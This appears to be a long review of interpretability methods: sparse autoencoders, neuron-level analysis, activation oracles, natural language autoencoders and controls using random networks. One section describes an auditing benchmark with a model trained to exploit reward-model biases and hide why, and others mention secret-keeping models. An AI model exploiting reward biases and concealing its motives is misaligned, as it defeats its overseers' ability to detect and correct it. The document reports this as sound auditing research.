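The figures are averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Choosing an SAE latent with the training examples instead of by its label raises the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the SAEs' poor detection comes from their labels. That is still no better than a classifier that counts words without using activations. Better labels wouldn't help with steering, where the latents chosen with examples did slightly worse. The linear probe is again a good detector but a poor direction for steering.

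### When nobody knows what to look for

All three tests start with a concept someone has already named. If researchers have labelled examples of that concept, a linear probe is the obvious choice. The best argument for dictionaries is that researchers can use them to find things they hadn't thought to label.

There is some evidence for this. While preparing the harmful-request data, Smith's team noticed that one of the most predictive latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, and they doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. Researchers also used SAEs to find the weekday and month circles.

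Kantamneni's team found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that mostly responded to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then showed that an SAE wasn't necessary to find the flaw. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and the places where it scored highest also pointed to punctuation. But by then they knew there was a flaw to find, so this isn't quite a fair comparison. It would be better to plant unknown flaws in datasets and give different researchers different tools to find them.

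Another latent appeared to detect ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with a standard grammar dataset really were ungrammatical. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of a sample of the dataset's labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels. Over all sentences the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. An ordinary probe also found many of the labelling errors.

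So dictionaries are useful for exploration, but the evidence that they find things other methods can't is thin.

### The model's own dictionary

In most current language models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's gate and input directions. SiLU, the function from the discussion of the R-lens, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards 0. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream. If the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is −2, then $a$ is SiLU(3) × −2 = 2.86 × −2 ≈ −5.7, so the neuron adds −5.7$w$. Since $a$ can be positive or negative, researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

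The output of the whole MLP is

$$\sum_i a_i w_i,$$

which has the same form as an SAE's decoder. But these are the vectors the model actually adds, so the sum is exact, and there is no penalty or dictionary size to choose. The inventory covers only what the MLPs write, however, and not what attention moves between positions.

Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and they used neurons to trace circuits. The obstacle to using neurons has been polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which would mean that researchers first have to separate the unrelated concepts packed into each neuron.

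*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Its author, Cammarata, works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions didn't mix unrelated concepts either, but their neurons were coarser, such as one for many kinds of car. The number of neurons therefore seems to determine how fine-grained this inventory is, much as dictionary size does for an SAE, except that the model's developers choose the number of neurons.

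Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization, a process in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata stresses that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

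That second choice is a serious problem for the 90% figure, because an imaginative reader can connect almost any two concepts through a chain of associations. The pair "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated to anyone who hadn't seen the step between them. The neuron's history during training is better evidence than its final list of meanings.

Rejecting superposition also wouldn't show that each neuron responds to only one thing. In an example Bricken's team gave in 2023, four contexts are equally common, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first context, the model can't distinguish the other three, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that mixes two contexts, even though nothing is in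 superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes further cases, such as a model that stores concepts along directions that are at right angles to one another but don't line up with its neurons. One has to examine neurons directly to find out what they do.

### Auditing neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

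AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model, given only a description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The researchers then removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair.

The simulation is impressive because it tests whether a description is precise enough to stand in for the neuron. The 95% is less impressive because the comparison was with random text. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, very few random passages will mention Colorado, so even a vague description would do well. Hard negatives like those in AxBench would be more informative. A random-direction baseline matters too, because the strongest activations along almost any direction may share a theme. Tigges's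 team included such baselines in the analysis of modes, but the 95% does not come from a comparison with other directions.

The sparsity result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in Granite.

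The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The Gemma-2-9B dictionary with the living-room latent uses about 114 latents per token at its layer. This comparison is rough, and it favours the SAE because the SAE's reconstruction loses information. Still, nobody could read the full list of active neurons for even one token. Arora's result need not conflict with this, because tracing one answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

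In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. That may not hold for the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. But Goodfire's sparsity figure of 7.8% left out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, and a better way of ranking the neurons lowers this to 12%.

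### What a neuron writes

Most earlier studies labelled neurons by the text that activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using the J-lens to decode its output vector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

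One study found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers, across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% is a share of cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, or add one concept at its positive pole and another at its negative pole, without adding two at once. The J-lens could also miss part of what a neuron adds, since it decodes only effects on words the model might output. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a neuron with mixed inputs must have a meaningless output.

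*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by their top passages, descriptions and J-lens readings, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents compare similarly with these methods, but neurons need no extra training.

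For steering, adding the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This is encouraging because the vectors are already in the model and need no extra training, but AxBench shows that trained steering methods can be far worse than a prompt. As with the pain direction, random vectors of matched strength are a necessary control.

Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neuron analysis suggested that most of the methods tested for removing knowledge of cyberattacks hide it instead. These applications are closer than detection tests to the exploratory work that people defend SAEs for. Comparing neurons and SAEs directly on such applications would be more useful than another detection test.

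### What would separate the two views

Researchers who use learned dictionaries and those who use single neurons both describe the model's computation as a sum of vectors, and both have trouble interpreting weak activations. Smith and colleagues report that small SAE activations often don't seem interpretable. Tigges's team finds that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activations, and that descriptions fit best there. Goodfire also accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

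They could both be right about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The residual stream also needs more compression. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so about 459,000 neurons write into a space of 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron has a single clear function. On this view, a learned dictionary might be the right tool for the residual stream but unnecessary for the MLPs.

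Disagreement remains over why several meanings share a neuron. Those meanings should usually be unrelated if networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, but related if neurons grow offshoots, as recursive generalization proposes. To test this, researchers could take neurons with two modes, draw a strongly activating passage from each mode, and mix these pairs with pairs drawn from different neurons in the same layer. Judges who don't know where the pairs came from would then try to pick out those from a single neuron. They should score near chance if packing is arbitrary and well above chance if recursive generalization is right.

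Whether neurons make a better inventory than learned dictionaries is a separate question, and answering it requires testing both the same way. One could describe the output of one MLP with its neurons, with SAE latents and with random directions, allow each the same number of active entries per token, and have the same agent write all the labels. One would then replace the real activations with ones simulated from the labels and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The random directions should pass through the same kind of gate as the neurons. The gate multiplies two readings, which produces many small values and a few large ones even when the directions are meaningless, so the neurons would have an unfair advantage if only they were gated.

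## Can activations be translated into sentences?

A list of words or active latents doesn't show how its items relate to each other, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in prose. However, language models can write plausible descriptions even when they have little information about the activations.

### From patching to activation oracles

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a family of methods that need little or no training. The researcher takes an activation from one run of a model, inserts it into a second run with a different prompt, and lets the model continue the text. For example, the activation at "Jordan" could replace the activation at "X" in "The sport that X plays is". The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight to the model's output layer.

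In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, a dataset for training a model to answer questions about activations. The researchers know the answers because they come from the prompt that produced the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the prompt asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents such paradoxes.

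Karvonen and colleagues built on this in 2025 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list the training tasks as LatentQA, yes-no classification, and predicting the text before or after the activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. After its second layer, the method adds the activation $v$ to the residual stream vector $r$ at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length as $r$:

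$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \|r\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

A probe needs labelled examples for each new property, while an oracle only needs a new question. But Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracles often gave vague answers or invented details. Oracles based on Qwen models also tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy test, this gave 50% accuracy, but the AUROC was 0.83, so the scores behind the answers contained much more information than the answers did.

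### Reading the activations or guessing?

An oracle is a language model with knowledge of its own, so a correct answer needn't come from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked for this in tests that earlier studies had used, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They gave a language model the question and the original text, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline was right 64% of the time, the same as a model trained on LatentQA, while Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored higher than both methods. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that a method found anything in the activations that wasn't already in the text.

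Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people, which the describing model couldn't know. Both methods scored 0% on all six attributes, such as favourite food. When the describing model had also learned such facts, the LatentQA method averaged 24%. But it averaged 27% on a target model that had never learned them, so the answers seem to have come from the describing model's memory. Guessing may account for part of both figures, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. A linear probe averaged only 25%, so the activations may have contained little information about these attributes.

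Bauer and colleagues describe a related problem, text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text. To discourage this, they had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write new training questions about the second part that the text of the first part wouldn't easily answer. The new questions produced the largest single improvement in their recipe, though they describe the overall gains in capability as marginal.

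### Blind spots

Oracles can also fail to report something that is clearly present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". An ordinary oracle, trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, named the secret word in 94% of cases. An oracle trained on the secret-keeping model's own activations named it in only 35%, and oracles trained on models with a different secret named it in 71%.

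An oracle's blind spot depends on which model it was trained on. When reading a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. A likely reason is that the secret word left a trace in most of the training activations but was rarely the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

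A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, though the probe may partly have recognised the particular fine-tuned model rather than the word. In a causal test, undoing the oracle's extra training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. The information apparently reached the oracle but was lost before it produced an answer. The study covers five words and one base model, and the effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret.

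Asking the same question several times won't necessarily catch this. On a similar secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% and kept 19.4% of the items. Agreement filters out random mistakes, but oracles with a blind spot often gave the wrong word with high confidence.

### Natural language autoencoders

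Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which they introduced in May 2026. It consists of two fine-tuned copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of several short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If its output is $R(z)$, the error is

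$$\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the real activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because it outputs discrete words and the reconstruction error has no gradient with respect to them. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the descriptions that give lower error more likely.

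The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always predicting the average activation. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

This reward doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions while their FVE rose. The researchers therefore prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and first trained both copies on the resulting summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French before reconstruction. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

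NLAs trained for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were tested on five tasks with known answers. Performance improved during training for all three models, but sometimes only a little. On text classification, for example, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86%. The Opus NLA did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE, though differences between the models make this hard to interpret. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these results don't show that NLAs beat other methods.

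Causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and steered Opus with the difference between the two. Opus then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although the steering worked only about half the time.

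This edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus give odd numbers more often, with a larger effect than a random vector. This is better evidence because the edit didn't mention the new answer. But Opus's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up through the public interface.

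### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator find out why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that these were documented biases.

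Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data had win rates of 12% to 15% with an NLA and under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools such as SAEs. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fabricated documents, they did well with search alone and NLAs did not improve their results.

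Two features of the set-up made the task easier for the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a representation of reward model bias. NLAs trained at later layers mentioned individual biases but not the general idea, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fabricated documents. It could have used that knowledge instead of reading the information from the activation, as the describing models did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Its descriptions would still help an auditor, but they wouldn't show that the activation contained the information. One could check this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

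NLAs have also been useful outside benchmarks. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.

### Accurate reconstruction from false claims

For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA produced the false claim that the text cited a chronicle called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. A made-up example shows how training might reward such a claim. Suppose the activation is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number reflects Korean history and the second reflects court records. The true but vague description "Korean history" might give a reconstruction of (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. Naming the chronicle might give (0.6, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04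 = 0.08. The false description scores better because both copies associate the chronicle with court records.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation well and still be wrong about what the activation represents. The reconstruction score also applies to the whole description, so it doesn't show which claims to believe, a problem that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

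*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their assertions. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The share of unsupported assertions may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because a correct claim that Opus plans to rhyme with "rabbit" would also lack support in the text.

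Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor models the range of activations that fit a description instead of producing a single best estimate. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

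In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) instead had a language model judge the claims in each description, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it for 50 steps at the end made the claims substantially more accurate. However, the judge can check only claims about the text. They also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. For example, descriptions mentioned plausible techniques for solving maths problems more often early in training and then less often, while reconstruction kept improving.

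### Writing text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write examples instead of descriptions. In November 2026 they introduced the maximally activating example metamodel (MAEM), which takes a direction $v$ and writes a short text $x$ that should activate it. The researchers run the text through the unmodified target model and compute

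$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x)),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ and the cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths. If $v$ = (1, 0) and a text has two tokens with activations (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores. Anyone with the target model can check the result with one forward pass, without trusting a second network's reading of the text.

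A MAEM trained for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B was given activations from unseen passages. A single generated text averaged a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original activation, after subtracting the mean activation from both, and the best of 64 texts averaged 0.87. The best match in 10 million tokens of ordinary text averaged 0.60, and NLA descriptions scored 0.64 to 0.74. This comparison favors the MAEM because its training rewards nearly the same measure.

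The next test used 512 latents from an SAE that wasn't used in training. For 89% of the latents, at least one of eight generated texts activated the latent. For 31%, the best text activated it more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens. But 6.5% of the latents stayed inactive through 64 attempts. Failures were most common for rare latents and those that depend on position, such as latents for lists and tables.

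The table shows how often each method revealed a known concept. In the steering vector test, a language model had to pick the right concept from ten options after reading the method's output. In the other two tests, the concept had to appear by name in the output.

| Method | Steering vectors for text concepts | Steering vectors for behaviours | Unnamed theme of a passage | Intermediate step of a question |
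| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| J-lens, same layer | 85.3% | 71.4% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search of ordinary text | 61.4% | 51.3% | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The MAEM and the NLA are about equally good on steering vectors, and the NLA is better at naming unstated concepts. But the NLA writes about four times as much text, which gives it more chances to include the right word. When a judge corrected for chance matches, the NLA's lead on unnamed themes shrank to 38% against 31%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The J-lens is also at a disadvantage because it provides only ten tokens from one layer. Combining eight layers raised its score on intermediate steps to 41.3%.

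A forward pass can show that a text activates the direction, but not which part of the text activates it or what other texts would. Suppose a latent responds to any European capital and all eight texts mention Paris. Every text passes the check, but a reader would conclude that the latent responds only to Paris. Something like this happened when De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe latents from the generated examples. The examples were too similar to each other, and the descriptions covered only 38% of the unseen passages that activated the latents, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary text.

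The MAEM can also add its own associations. For a passage about a telegram, a ration book and a missing man, it produced a sentence containing the word "war". The word may reflect the activation, or it may simply fit the sentence. Replacing "war" with a neutral word and rerunning the forward pass would show how much it contributes to the score.

### What it takes to check a description

A description can be accurate and still not explain the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with behaviours they found in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and predicted whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.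 Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE didn't improve its predictions.

The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. NLAs may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, as with the Russian answers, but researchers have to test those hypotheses by other means.

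The comparison with a reader who has only the text also depends on how capable that reader is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. That suggests the descriptions contain information that Qwen3-8B doesn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might learn nothing new from the NLA.

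Suppose an NLA describes a model as thinking of Mars on the multi-step question whose answer is "red". The prompt doesn't mention Mars, so we can't check the description against it directly. A capable model could also infer Mars from the question, so we need to show that the description depends on the activation. One test is to keep the question the same, patch in an activation from a question about Neptune, and see whether the model's answer and the NLA's description both change. Another is to change "Mars" to "Neptune" in the description, rebuild an activation from each version, and steer the model with the difference. If the answer changes to "blue", and unrelated edits of the same size don't do this, the description has good causal support. If the answer doesn't change, the description may still be right, since steering this way often failed even in the rabbit example.

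## How often does convincing structure turn out to be an artefact?

No one has measured an overall rate. But researchers have tried many of these methods on cases where there was little or nothing to find, such as networks with random weights, and the results often looked convincing anyway.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, so a method for finding learned concepts should do badly on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested SAEs this way. They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

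- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model whose weights are all Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every input token, so that "cat" looks different each time it occurs.

The last version is a control, where any description of a latent should fail. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

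This can happen because a random network still computes its activations from the text. It turns "nature" into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can give that vector its own latent, and "the word 'nature'" is then an accurate description of the latent. The same holds for any input that is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same sparse list $z$ with new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

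The latents in trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each latent's activity over the vocabulary. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it was usually lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy isn't a good sign by itself, though, since the control had the highest entropy without representing anything describable.

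The result also depends on the size of the model. Random versions of the smallest Pythia scored noticeably worse than the trained one, and Bricken's team found in 2023 that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. According to a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers think the result is valid but partly explained by the labelling procedure. SAEs may still find something in trained models, but a high average score for descriptions isn't evidence that they do.

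Good reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't strong evidence that activations are sums of sparse concepts, because k-means clustering, which doesn't assume this, can also explain most of the variance. *stefanhex's shortform* describes a weekend experiment that replaced each activation in the smallest Pythia model with the centre of the nearest k-means cluster. With roughly 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, this explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs do, though better SAEs exceed 90%.

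stefanhex tentatively got similar numbers on random data but warned readers not to trust them. The warning looks justified. Choosing one of 16,000 clusters conveys about 14 bits. For Gaussian noise that is equally wide in all 512 dimensions, information theory limits the variance that 14 bits can explain to

$$1 - 2^{-2 \times 14/512} \approx 4\%.$$

Either the code had a bug or the random data varied mostly along a few directions.

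### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because they tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. Its simplest example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, the researchers computed the correlation between each principal component and the sentence's sentiment, and some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these. The harder cases are effects much too large to be luck but just as large in a random network.

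To catch those, the paper proposes applying the same method to $B$ randomised networks and computing

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 networks it can go as low as 0.0099.

The paper repeated three well-known kinds of probing experiment with 100 random networks each:

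- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers slightly improved it and clearly beat the random ones.

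BERT's activations do contain some information about sentiment. But even a random network's average activation reflects which words are in the review, and words such as "awful" reveal much of its sentiment. The probe therefore doesn't show that BERT has computed anything beyond which words are present. The result for places agrees with Barenholtz's finding that word vectors already contain a good deal of geographical information.

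The control has to match the claim. One of the cheaper controls in the paper is a random rotation of the residual stream. This would leave the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe unchanged, because the probe can rotate its weights to match, so it can't test whether training produced the information. But it would be a good test of a claim that individual coordinates are meaningful. (The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang address yet another question, which is how much the probe can memorise.)

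*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. Suppose the input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting $B$ to 0 doesn't change the output, so $A$ alone appears to determine it, but setting $A$ to 0 doesn't change the output either, so the same reasoning points to $B$ alone. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 rules out the explanation with only $B$, because the output becomes 1 when that explanation predicts 0. The same test on $B$ rules out the explanation with only $A$. These tests are easy to choose because we know how the network works. We usually don't know this for a language model, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of only the one the method returned.

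### One neuron, three meanings

A common way to work out what a neuron represents is to read the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this with four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels had characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists, read alone, would have seemed to show clearly what the neuron represents.

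Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets had been drawn randomly. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain most of this by geometry. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Questions about songs lie near (3, 5), dated events lie near (3, −5), and every other sentence has a first number below 3. If we rank sentences by the first number, songs come top in one collection and events come top in the other, although the first number represents neither. A linear classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy, so BERT places them in different regions. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction will also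 share a theme, for the same reason that clusters do.

Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections. If the collections were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be less than one in a million.

This is an old result about an old model, and its "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final activation, not the hidden units inside an MLP. An activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, so there is more reason to expect a hidden unit to have a meaning of its own. The study therefore shows why researchers need to compare MLP neurons with random directions, but not that the neurons are no better. Later work has also tried to search more varied text. For example, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*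 (2024) notes that each of its sets of top prompts came from at least two parts of a large mixed dataset, though this is a fairly modest precaution.

### A few very large numbers

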